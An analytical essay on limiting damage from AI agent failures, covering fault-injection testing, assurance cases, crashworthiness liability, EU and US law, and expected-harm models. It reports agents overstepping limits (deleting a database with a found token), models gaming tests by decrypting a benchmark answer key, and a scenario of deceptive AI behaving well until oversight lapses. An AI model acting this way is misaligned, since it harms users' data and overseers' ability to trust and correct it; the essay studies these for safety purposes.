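**Rate of uncontained failures = failure rate × containment failure probability**

If an agent fails in less than one task in 1,000, and its limits fail to hold in less than one of those failures in 1,000, damage should get past the limits in less than one task in a million. By the rule of three, testing the two claims separately takes about 3,000 ordinary tasks and 3,000 deliberate failures, while testing the combined rate directly would take three million tasks. Each result has 95 percent confidence, so the combined claim has at least 90 percent. About 3,700 tests of each kind would raise that to 95 percent.

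This calculation works only if the deliberate failures resemble real ones. A test script that tries to delete a database stops when it is denied permission, but a persistent agent might look for another way to delete it. That persistence may also have caused the failure.

Butler and Finelli described a similar problem with backup programs, whose failures may be related in ways that testing would miss. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in ten billion hours if their failures were unrelated. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were unrelated.

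### What crash tests prove

One successful seat test is very weak statistical evidence, since a seat that fails nine times in ten could still pass it. Engineers trust the test because they understand why the seat held. A seat that withstands a 16 g pulse should also withstand a similar one at 12 g, because the strain on its parts rises with the load. Littlewood and Strigini say software has no such continuity. It tends to fail on particular combinations of events, so a program that handles heavy use may still fail on one unusual input.

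Tests also help engineers check their understanding. In high-reliability engineering, as Byrnes describes it, engineers compare many measurements from a test with their predictions. A mismatch can reveal something they overlooked, even if the part passed.

Larger tests include more of the interactions that matter in a crash. A seat test covers a seat and a dummy. A drop test, in which a section of fuselage falls onto a hard surface, also shows how the floor and frame crush beneath the seats. A full-scale test crashes a whole aircraft, including its wings and fuel system, but it is expensive and covers only one combination of speed and angle. Engineers have to simulate most other speeds, angles and passenger sizes, and they can check the simulations against the crash tests.

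Accident records help researchers choose which crashes to study. Thomson and Caiafa (1983), in *Structural Response of Transport Airplanes in Crash Situations*, summarized research that began with 933 airliner accidents from 1959 to 1979 and narrowed them to 176 survivable ones. The researchers identified hard landings, flights into obstacles, and accidents on the ground as the three main types. Buckled floors were the main cause of seat failure. Investigators had mostly concentrated on why aircraft crashed, and the records could not establish how the movement of the seat, floor and fuselage together affected the people on board.

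### Testing an agent's limits

An agent's owner can start by listing every login and tool the agent can use, then checking what each one allows. A login's intended purpose is a poor guide to what it allows, as the PocketOS token showed. Testing that token on a disposable storage volume would have revealed that it could delete data.

The owner can then assume that the agent will take the most damaging action it is permitted to take, as in the online retailer example. The resulting damage estimate doesn't require predicting the model's behavior, so it doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

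In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who specialize in showing that critical systems are safe, explain why arguments of this kind can be stronger than statistics. A civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. This argument is much more convincing than a calculation that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to explode. Similarly, giving an agent no means of deleting a database is better than relying on evidence that it rarely tries.

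Fault injection tests whether the limits work. A script replaces the model and attempts forbidden actions, such as following a link out of the permitted folder or sending a dummy password to an outside address. To test the retailer's daily cap, the script could request 21 refunds when the limit is 20. Staff can also stage an unannounced alarm and time how long someone takes to stop the agent.

A backup drill means restoring the data on a separate machine, without the agent's logins, and comparing the result with the original. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost a television season and only then learned that a backup had not worked. A drill might have revealed the problem while the original still existed.

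### Where inspection falls short

Checking permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. An agent that can read customer records and post to a public website can leak the records, even though each permission may look reasonable on its own. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check, and the order in which the agent uses them can matter too.

The barriers can also have flaws, as real sandboxes have shown. A complicated barrier is another piece of software with an unknown failure rate, so the limits of testing apply to it too. Simpler barriers are easier to verify. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers can analyze a system's reliability accurately only if few parts interact and their failures are simple to model.

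Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separate guards that check a system's behavior as it runs. A guard can be much simpler than the system it protects. For example, a reactor guard can use a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow to check whether the reactor is in a safe state, without tracking everything inside the core. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that each protective system adds hazards of its own, as when a fire extinguisher in an electronics bay fails.

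A more basic problem is that a limit covers only the harms someone thought to list. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, software failures in modern aircraft came from requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and no crash happened because software failed to meet its safety requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, the designers had not properly dealt with a fault in a single sensor, so perfectly verified software would not have prevented the crashes.

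Some harms from agents are even harder to anticipate. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner for information. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Few people would think to include this in a list of worst cases, though they might include deleting accounts.

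Byrnes argues that a list of prohibitions will not control a highly capable AI, because the AI will find loopholes however long the list is. This objection is stronger against written rules than against access limits, because a system can block every action that nobody has specifically allowed, without a list of forbidden ones. But a permitted action can still have harmful uses that the owner didn't foresee.

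In reply to Byrnes's doubts about applying high-reliability engineering to advanced AI, one reader argued that its methods could still make much narrower tasks reliable. Enforcing a refund cap is such a task. Engineers can specify exactly what the cap should do and understand how it works, so these methods work much better for the cap than for the agent. They work less well for a sandbox than for a cap, because a more capable agent might defeat the sandbox.

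### Claims a company can check now

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend presenting safety claims in an assurance case, which connects each claim to evidence through an explicit argument. Reviewers raise doubts about a claim, and the company must refute each one or accept it as a remaining risk. If a company claims that its agent cannot delete the customer database, a reviewer might ask whether a forgotten file contains a login that would let it do so. At PocketOS, that question could have led someone to find the token.

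Companies can already test claims about particular permissions, caps and recovery procedures. They have only partial evidence that a sandbox will contain an agent, and they cannot verify a limit on all possible damage. The retailer's worst case of $64,000 a day, for instance, covers only the five kinds of access in its table.

| Claim | How to check it | When to check again |
|---|---|---|
| This login cannot delete the customer database | Try it on a disposable copy with the same settings | When anyone changes the login or the database's settings |
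| The agent cannot refund more than $10,000 a day | Request refunds beyond each limit | When the payment software changes |
| Staff can stop the agent within ten minutes | Stage an alarm without warning | When staff or procedures change |
| Staff can restore last night's data within four hours | Restore it on a separate machine | On a regular schedule, because backups can fail unnoticed |
| The sandbox will hold an agent that tries to escape | Have skilled attackers and capable agents try, which gives only partial evidence | With each more capable model |
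| No failure can cost more than $64,000 a day | No complete check exists, because the list may omit some harms | Whenever someone identifies a new harm or route |

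## Should the law require survivable failure?

Carmakers already have a duty under US law to limit injuries in crashes they did not cause. There is a good case for a similar duty on companies that build and run AI agents, provided it adds to the duty to prevent failures instead of replacing it.

### Liability for making a crash worse

In February 1964 Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision thrust the steering shaft back into his head. The shaft was a single solid piece that ran from just ahead of the front tires to directly in front of the driver. Larsen sued General Motors, arguing that this design had made his injuries worse, though it had not caused the collision.

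General Motors replied that cars are not intended for collisions, so it had no duty to make them safer in one. Another federal appeals court had accepted that argument in *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), but the Eighth Circuit rejected it in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968). The court reasoned that carmakers know crashes will happen, and cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. It held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to protect people from unreasonable risks in a crash, though it does not have to build a crash-proof car. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the Corvair's design was negligent.

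Lawyers call this rule the crashworthiness doctrine. It spread unevenly at first. Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* describes how a federal judge predicted in 1972 that Maryland would follow *Larsen*, but a Maryland appeals court later rejected it. Most states eventually accepted the doctrine.

The manufacturer is liable only for the added injury. Suppose a collision would have broken a driver's leg, at a cost of $40,000, but a badly designed steering column also causes a head injury, which brings the total to $500,000. The manufacturer is liable for the extra $460,000, and whoever caused the collision is responsible for the first $40,000.

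General Motors objected that nobody could separate the two amounts reliably. The Eighth Circuit answered that juries make similar estimates in other cases, and that the difficulty didn't justify leaving an injured person with nothing. But courts still disagreed about who should prove the difference. In 1994, *The Parameters of Enhanced Injury Law in Colorado* called this one of the most hotly contested issues in the field. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, sided largely with victims in 1998. Under its rule, the victim must show that the defect increased the harm. If the evidence can't separate the added harm from the rest, the manufacturer is liable for all the harm.

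### From crashing cars to crashing code

In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), the legal scholar Bryan Choi proposes extending the doctrine to software that can injure people, such as that in self-driving cars, delivery drones and medical devices. Software errors, like car crashes, are statistically inevitable, so Choi would require makers to provide for safer failures rather than prevent every failure.

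The argument starts from a problem with ordinary negligence law, which asks whether a company took reasonable care. Margot Kaminski explains in a review for Jotwell that software is too complex for programmers to guarantee it will never crash. A company can spend any amount on checking its code and still miss an error basic enough to appall a jury, so the error is weak evidence of how careful the company was.

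Choi thinks courts can judge what happens during a software failure more easily than whether programmers should have prevented it. Suppose a delivery robot's navigation program freezes and the robot runs over someone's foot. A court would examine whether the robot used known methods of fault tolerance, which keep a system safe when part of it fails, and would not have to decide whether the programmers should have found the bug. One such method is a separate circuit that applies the brakes whenever the navigation program stops responding.

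This approach has a practical advantage for AI agents as well. A court would find it very hard to establish that an agent's failure rate should have been one in a million instead of one in 100,000, but it can find out whether the agent's login could delete a database.

The 1968 *Larsen* decision kept the existing duty to build cars without defects that cause accidents and added a duty to limit injuries. Choi, however, would drop the first kind of duty for software and base liability solely on whether the software had adequate fault tolerance. A company whose agent made constant errors could then escape liability by containing them reasonably well, even if some damage still got through. Common failures are easy to measure, so a court could reasonably hold a company responsible for an agent that fails once in 50 tasks. Relieving companies of that responsibility makes sense only for failures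 too rare to test for.

### Measuring the added harm

A car crash would probably cause some injury even in a well-designed car, and that injury provides a baseline for measuring the harm a bad design adds. A software failure may have no such baseline. If a 48-hour delay would have let the owner cancel a mistaken deletion, nearly all the harm counts as added harm, and a duty to limit damage becomes liability for almost all of it.

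That result is reasonable if the missing protection was cheap and would have worked. Calculating the harm due to the missing protection can even be easier than it is for a car, because nobody has to estimate how much force a skull would have withstood. The online retailer in the earlier example could have limited its agent to 400 customer records a day. If the agent instead leaks all 50,000 in one day, the missing limit accounts for at least 49,600 of them, or $496,000 at $10 each.

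The calculation fails when nobody knows whether the protection would have held. If an agent breaks out of a weak sandbox, its owner can argue that it would have broken out of a strong one too. Experts could rerun the model in the stronger sandbox, but a single run in which it stayed inside would prove little. Under the American Law Institute's rule, the victim would still have to show that the weak sandbox increased the harm before the company had to separate the added harm from the rest. Victims will find it much easier to win cases about missing caps and backups than about escapes.

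### Choosing the standard

Courts would also have to decide how much protection is enough. In *Larsen*, the Eighth Circuit applied a standard of reasonable care under the state of the art at the time, and quoted a test that weighs the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of preventing it. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) reports that most US courts now use some version of this test to decide whether a product's design is defective.

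The test closely resembles the formula for expected harm. Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers, one in 1,000 of them loses data to a mistaken deletion each year, and the average loss is $50,000. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. If keeping deleted data for 48 hours would prevent most of that and cost $60,000, a jury could easily find that the company was unreasonable to omit this safeguard.

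The standard has to account for a product's purpose. In 1974 the Fourth Circuit considered a Volkswagen microbus whose front seats were so far forward that little space was left to absorb a collision. The court ruled for Volkswagen, reasoning that this layout made the vehicle roomy and cheap and that the fair comparison was with other vans, not ordinary cars. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that can change files isn't defective merely because a chatbot that can't change them would be safer.

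When courts decide case by case, companies learn the standard only after the damage. Aircraft designers know before they build a seat that it has to pass a 16 g test. No regulator has set an equivalent test for agents, and two juries could reach opposite conclusions about the same sandbox. The best candidates for fixed rules are limits that a company can check, such as a minimum delay before deletion or a regular restoration drill. A rule that only required a "secure sandbox" would leave the jury with the hardest question, which is what counts as secure.

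Meeting a fixed rule need not end a company's responsibility. When Congress created federal safety standards for cars in 1966, it said that complying with them would not exempt anyone from ordinary liability. Companies therefore have a clear minimum to meet and a reason to do more when they know that minimum is inadequate.

### Lost money and private data

The most serious obstacle is the type of harm. The crashworthiness cases involved bodily injuries, and Choi's proposal covers systems that can injure people. Most agent failures so far have made people lose data, time or money. US courts generally don't allow a negligence or product liability claim for a purely financial loss, which they leave to contract law. They have disagreed about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

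Contracts usually favor the seller. According to the law professor Michael Rustad, software companies use license agreements to disclaim all meaningful warranties and cap damages. A business can sometimes negotiate better terms or buy insurance, so it may be acceptable to let its contract determine its protection, but outsiders have no contract to negotiate. The Eighth Circuit suggested in *Larsen* that the duty of care might extend to other people injured when someone uses a product, but that duty would still cover only physical injury.

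Courts have good reasons to be cautious about financial losses. A single outage can delay thousands of people's work, and if all of them could sue over the cost, the company could owe far more than it gained from the service. Privacy losses are hard to price because the harm from a leak varies so much from person to person. A legislature could deal with both problems by choosing which losses qualify for compensation and setting a fixed sum for each leaked record. Judges would find this much harder to do by extending a rule about steering columns.

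It is also unclear whether an AI model is a "product". Courts have traditionally separated physical products from services, but Sharkey argues that this distinction works badly for AI and would treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Courts similarly expanded manufacturers' liability when cars and mass-produced goods brought new dangers.

### Who pays for a deleted database?

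The deletion at PocketOS shows how hard it would be to divide responsibility. The agent ran on one company's model and another company's software, used an overly powerful token that it found in a file, and deleted data held by a third company.

| Party | What it might have done to limit the damage | Main difficulty with a claim against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | Very little, since it controlled neither the token nor the backups | Its part was the mistake itself, so the claim would be about prevention |
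| Tool maker (Cursor) | Stop the agent from using credentials it had not been given for the task | The tool may be unable to tell which credentials the user meant to allow |
| Infrastructure host (Railway) | Apply its website's 48-hour deletion delay to its API | Its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes the backups |
| Deployer (PocketOS) | Keep a recent copy elsewhere and test what the token could do | It is also the victim, so its own share reduces what it can recover |

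The host seems to have had the best opportunity to limit the damage. It had already built the delay for its website, so it would struggle to argue that the protection was impractical. One change to the API would also have protected every customer, whereas each customer has to set up its own backups.

Suppose the incident cost PocketOS $100,000. With the delay in place, the company might have lost $10,000 to a short outage. With a nightly copy stored elsewhere, it might have lost $20,000. The missing delay therefore added $90,000 and the missing copy $80,000. Together these exceed the whole loss because either protection would have saved most of the data. A court can't charge each party for all the harm it could have avoided, so it would have to divide the $90,000 according to fault. If a jury assigned 50 percent to the host, 10 percent to the tool maker and 40 percent to PocketOS, the company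 could recover $54,000.

The remaining $10,000 would have been lost even with the delay. Whoever is responsible for the mistake should bear that loss, and that may include the model developer. Sharkey points out that component makers can be liable for defective components. The Supreme Court has held that the maker of a turbine could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. A developer that knows its model tends to use any password it finds might have a similar duty to warn toolmakers. But PocketOS would have to show that the model was defective, and one bad guess is weak evidence of that.

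This assumes the contracts between these companies allow such claims. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would void contracts that shift a leading AI developer's liability onto other businesses. It would also let a court hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. A victim could then collect the full amount from one of them, and each party's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. Joint liability helps victims who can't work out which company failed, but a developer might have to pay for harm caused by a host's missing backups, which it can't control.

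### The law in December 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring survivable failure. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to do this. This duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Companies that use the system have separate duties, such as monitoring it and assigning people to oversee it.

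The article does not require backups. It ‌covers "high-risk" systems, which are mainly those with listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety parts in regulated products. A coding agent at a small software company would usually fall outside it, even if it had access that could destroy the business. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

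The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers more software, but fewer victims can claim under it. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume it.

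The directive covers destroyed or corrupted data, which goes well beyond the crashworthiness cases. But only individuals can claim, and only for data they don't use professionally, so PocketOS would have no claim, though someone whose agent wipes the family photographs might. Privacy violations and purely financial losses don't create liability under the directive by themselves, although data protection law may cover a leak. A victim who can restore the data from a backup at no cost may also have no loss to claim.

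The EU planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law after the recent agent incidents, including calls for it to cover harm during testing, before a product goes on sale. The product directive probably wouldn't cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were part of an internal test.

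The United States has no federal law that specifically requires AI companies to limit the damage their agents do. Several proposals would make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems and allow claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers.

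The SAFE AI Act would go further. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on November 19, 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. By December 4 the bill was a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that most measures would take effect only after 18 months.

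Unlike the crashworthiness doctrine, that rule would make the developer pay for harm its model caused to an outsider, whether or not the developer had left out a reasonable protection. The developer could then choose the cheapest way to reduce the harm, through better training, tighter limits or both, and a court would not have to judge whether its sandbox was adequate. But a developer can't control every limit on an agent that someone else runs, so the draft's approach fits a company testing its own models better than a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

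## When does limiting damage do more good than preventing failures?

When most of the harm comes from the few failures that escape containment, halving the number of failures does almost the same amount of good as halving the share that escape. The choice then depends on which is cheaper and whether improving one makes the other worse.

### Counting the failures that escape

The average severity in the simple formula for expected harm hides the difference between a failure that a limit stops and one that gets past it. The containment failure probability, written here as *q*, separates them:

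**Expected harm = tasks × failure rate × [(1 − *q*) × contained loss + *q* × uncontained loss]**

Suppose a company gives its agents one million tasks and one in 10,000 fails, which makes 100 failures. In 95 of them, the limits contain the damage and each failure costs $1,000. In the other five (*q* = 5 percent), the damage spreads beyond the limits and each failure costs $1 million.

| Change | Contained failures | Escapes | Expected harm |
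|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | $5,095,000 |
| Halve the failure rate | 47.5 | 2.5 | $2,547,500 |
| Halve *q* | 97.5 | 2.5 | $2,597,500 |
| Halve the uncontained loss | 95 | 5 | $2,595,000 |
| Remove contained losses altogether | 95 | 5 | $5,000,000 |

The five failures that escape containment account for 98 percent of the harm. Eliminating all harm from the other 95 would reduce the total by less than 2 percent, so a company that only gets better at cleaning up ordinary mistakes barely reduces its risk.

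Halving the failure rate saves $50,000 more than halving *q* because it also removes 50 contained failures. Halving the uncontained loss saves about as much as either. The company might do that by splitting its customer records between two databases with separate logins, so an agent that breaks into one gets only half the records.

The results depend heavily on how bad an escape is.

| Uncontained loss | Expected harm | Share from escapes | After halving the failure rate | After halving *q* | After removing contained losses |
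|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $145,000 | 34% | $72,500 | $122,500 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $595,000 | 84% | $297,500 | $347,500 | $500,000 |
| $1 million | $5,095,000 | 98% | $2,547,500 | $2,597,500 | $5,000,000 |
| $100 million | $500,095,000 | 99.98% | $250,047,500 | $250,097,500 | $500,000,000 |

Removing the contained losses is the best of these three changes only if an escape costs less than $19,000. At $19,000 each, five escapes cost as much as 95 contained failures.

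The $1 million cost per escape is an average, and a very rare disaster can account for most of it. If 999 escapes in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the remaining one costs $10 billion, the average rises to about $11 million, and the disaster accounts for 91 percent of that. At five escapes per million tasks, the company would run an average of 200 million tasks before such a disaster occurred.

A company can therefore misjudge its risk from its own records. With 10,000 tasks a month, it would have about 12 failures a year and a 55 percent chance of no escapes. In a year without an escape, it would lose about $12,000 and might decide that ordinary mistakes were its main problem, even though its expected harm is about $611,000 a year, almost all of it from escapes.

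### Fewer failures, but worse ones

The formula treats the failure rate and *q* as separate quantities, but a new model can change both. On tests that a weaker model would probably just have failed, Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identify the benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key.

Suppose a new model halves the failure rate, but 10 percent of its failures escape instead of 5 percent. The company still has five escapes, and its expected harm falls by only 1 percent. If 15 percent escape, expected harm rises by 48 percent instead.

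*q* can also rise because training may first remove the clumsy mistakes, which the limits would have stopped anyway, even if no barrier gets weaker and no model gets better at escaping. If training prevents 50 of the 95 contained failures and none of the escapes, the failure rate halves, *q* doubles, and the harm hardly changes. A company that tracks only its failure rate would count this as a great success. Counting escapes per task avoids this mistake, though escapes are rare enough that the estimate will be uncertain.

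*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more capable AI may also strengthen safeguards, depending on how people develop and use it. For example, a capable model could search a sandbox for holes before the company puts an agent inside.

The worst case for the formula is a model that behaves well in order to gain more freedom. Dung and Mai describe how a deceptive system could encourage people to deploy it or extend its capabilities, then cause a catastrophe once they can no longer prevent it. People would loosen its limits because it rarely failed in tests, so prevention and containment would fail together.

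### Do people take more risks when they feel protected?

Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully when protection improves. The idea became prominent in 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman examined US car safety standards and concluded that they had no overall effect. He theorized that drivers responded to the extra safety by driving more aggressively. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about HIV prevention, notes that later research proved his results wrong.

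The effect does appear in some experiments. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) had people wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although the helmet could not protect them from anything in the tests and the researchers had presented it only as part of the eye tracker.

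Evidence from the road is more mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* reviews one study that found helmets made no difference to cyclists' speed and another that found men rode faster in them but women did not. A meta-analysis found that helmets reduced injuries overall, with limited evidence of negative effects.

Even when people compensate for protection by taking more risks, most of the benefit can remain. *The Potential Impact of Preventive HIV Vaccines in China* modeled a vaccine that would avert 23 percent of infections over a decade, and still 18 percent in the worst case for compensation.

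A review by Hedlund in 2000, summarized in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), concluded that compensation happens in some settings and not others, depending on how visible the protection is, how much people think it helps, what they gain by changing their behavior, and how much control they have. All four factors suggest that compensation should be strong with AI agents. A company knows it has installed a sandbox and expects it to work. It saves staff time by checking less, and it decides how much access to grant.

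Companies already supervise agents less closely when protection improves, often on purpose. Anthropic says that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight, and it offers a preconfigured container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended. It also reports that, at business customers that adopted Claude Code's automated check, people who use the check submit about 25 percent more code changes. This increase is not evidence that harm rose, and the adopters may already have been more productive.

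Some users would also have taken the risk without the protection. Before the automated check existed, people tired of approval requests could turn them all off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. For people who would have done so, a sandbox or an automated check is a safer option.

The International Risk Governance Council's *Resource guide on resilience* (2018) warns that resilience may fail to discourage inappropriate risk-seeking. But prevention has the same drawback. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how a good safety record makes organizations complacent, until everyday practice drifts away from the written procedures. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that, among AI systems that would seek power in unintended ways, the greater worry is those that behave well enough for people to want them, because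 few people will deploy systems too unreliable to be useful.

Suppose the company in the example halves *q* and then gives its agents twice as many tasks. It again has five escapes, and the expected harm is $5,195,000, slightly more than before the improvement. The company may consider this a good trade because twice as much work gets done, but a stranger whose records leak in one of those escapes gets nothing from the extra work.

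Growth on this scale is realistic. Anthropic found that coding agent activity appears in more than twice the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as it did in late 2025. If the number of tasks grew in proportion, halving the failure rate would not reduce the total number of failures.

Companies may also take fewer precautions when other companies take more. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI, and a specialist that adapts the AI for particular uses. In this model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can backfire, while suitable standards for both companies produce more safety and better performance than no regulation. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to be wary of requiring sandboxes from companies that use agents while requiring nothing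 from model developers.

### Resilience and anticipation

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argues that it is usually better to learn from errors and recover from them.

As Wildavsky explains in *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, anticipation means that a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. A ban on selling a drug is anticipation, while an industry that can create drugs for new diseases provides resilience. Anticipation is better only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much to do, and then act on that knowledge.

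An online retailer can meet most of these conditions for oversized refunds. Nobody met them for the agent that gave its own account the name of a coworker it was supposed to question.

Containment of agents draws on both of Wildavsky's strategies, anticipation and resilience. A refund cap is partly anticipation, because somebody had to foresee that refunds could go wrong, even if they did not know why. A tested backup is closer to resilience, because it restores lost files whatever deleted them. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports some kinds of containment more than others.

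It also has an important exception. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when a small error could cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But people can imagine a potentially limitless number of disasters. If a society prepares for all of them, it may use up its resources on disasters that never happen, but if it ignores them, it may miss the few that could destroy it.

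In *Searching for Safety*, a Cato Institute review of the book, Martin Katzman agreed with most of it but thought that good risk management needs both strategies. He considered prevention fruitful for familiar technology whose failures are not catastrophic, and suggested that a general ability to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar technology. This gives no clear answer for AI agents, which are unfamiliar and might also fail catastrophically. Katzman added that resilience includes spreading the cost of accidents, because people find a technology least acceptable when its costs fall on a few victims. By that standard, a company that restores its own data after an agent's mistake but leaves outsiders to cover their own losses is only partly resilient.

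Narayanan and Kapoor apply the idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience more broadly than containment, to include both making harm less severe and making it less likely that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, causes any harm. They argue mainly against nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, which they consider brittle because one leaked model or one cheaper training method could defeat it. Their essay is therefore weak support for the claim that containing an agent's failures matters more than making them rarer, since patching a browser so that an attack never works also counts as resilience.

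Many of their proposals, including early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for researchers, would be useful whoever is right about the future of AI. They acknowledge that other measures involve a conflict. Open model releases, for example, would spread defensive tools but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

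They also reject using probabilities for catastrophic AI risks, because there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model to calculate from. This is a fair objection to the $10 billion disaster in the example above, whose probability is invented. It applies much less to the rest of the formula, since a company can count its wrong refunds and test its limits.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. That would be valuable, but until it happens, resilience offers less protection in practice than in theory.

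### When there is no second try

Resilience helps only if people can survive the error. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, finds that reducing risk and building resilience are about equally suitable for many poorly understood threats. During the Black Death, Venice quarantined incoming ships without knowing that a bacterium caused the disease, and Baum counts the quarantine as both risk reduction and resilience. But Baum thinks little could make people more resilient to AI vastly more powerful than humanity, so reducing the probability of such AI may do more good.

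*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the much stronger claim that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. In the formula, *q* would then be 1, so only lowering the failure rate or not building the system would reduce the expected harm.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a blog post by the AI company Mechanize, criticizes the best-known book that makes this case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Mechanize objects that the book relies on parables and vague theory and offers nothing that data could prove false. The company has a commercial interest in continued AI development, but its complaint is reasonable because an untestable prediction is hard to assess. The complaint does not settle whether the danger is real.

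Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals disastrously different from people's, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until later measurements effectively ruled that out. The comparison gives only limited support for waiting, because companies are building more capable AI while researchers try to find out whether it is dangerous, whereas measuring an asteroid's path does not bring it any closer.

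### Can safety make the eventual failure worse?

Some philosophers have questioned whether preventing failures is good when a system that might fail keeps getting more powerful. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk four feet up. Handing over the chalk would be wrong, because a better grip would let the climber get much higher before falling.

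Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

1. A serious safety failure, such as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the highly implausible conclusion that people should not make AI safer. They exclude from the argument measures such as aircraft maintenance checklists, which do not obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time.

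One reply is that people could limit the harm from a failure. The counterargument is that damage is easy to cause and hard to undo, just as anyone can make a ripple in a pond but removing it takes very precise work. This is true of leaks and deaths but not of many deletions, because restoring a backup recovers 50,000 records about as easily as 50, without anyone having to trace what happened to each.

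They also argue that softening measures could make the timing of failures less predictable, which would raise the average loss if the potential damage grows quickly. Suppose a failure costs $4 million in year two, $16 million in year four and $64 million in year six. A failure that is certain to happen in year four costs $16 million, but one that is equally likely to happen in year two or year six costs $34 million on average. However, they give no evidence that backups or access limits make the timing of failures less predictable.

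A more serious weakness is the focus on the first failure. Suppose the cost of a failure doubles every year, as in those figures, and AI fails every two years. Over eight years the four failures cost $4 million, $16 million, $64 million and $256 million, a total of $340 million. If a safety measure halves the failure rate, so that AI fails only in years four and eight, the first failure costs four times as much, but the total falls to $272 million.

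Cappelen and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply and respond that if the argument works for one climb, it works for every climb. It does here, since the second failure is also worse with the safety measure, at $256 million instead of $16 million. But the total is still lower, because there are fewer failures in the same number of years.

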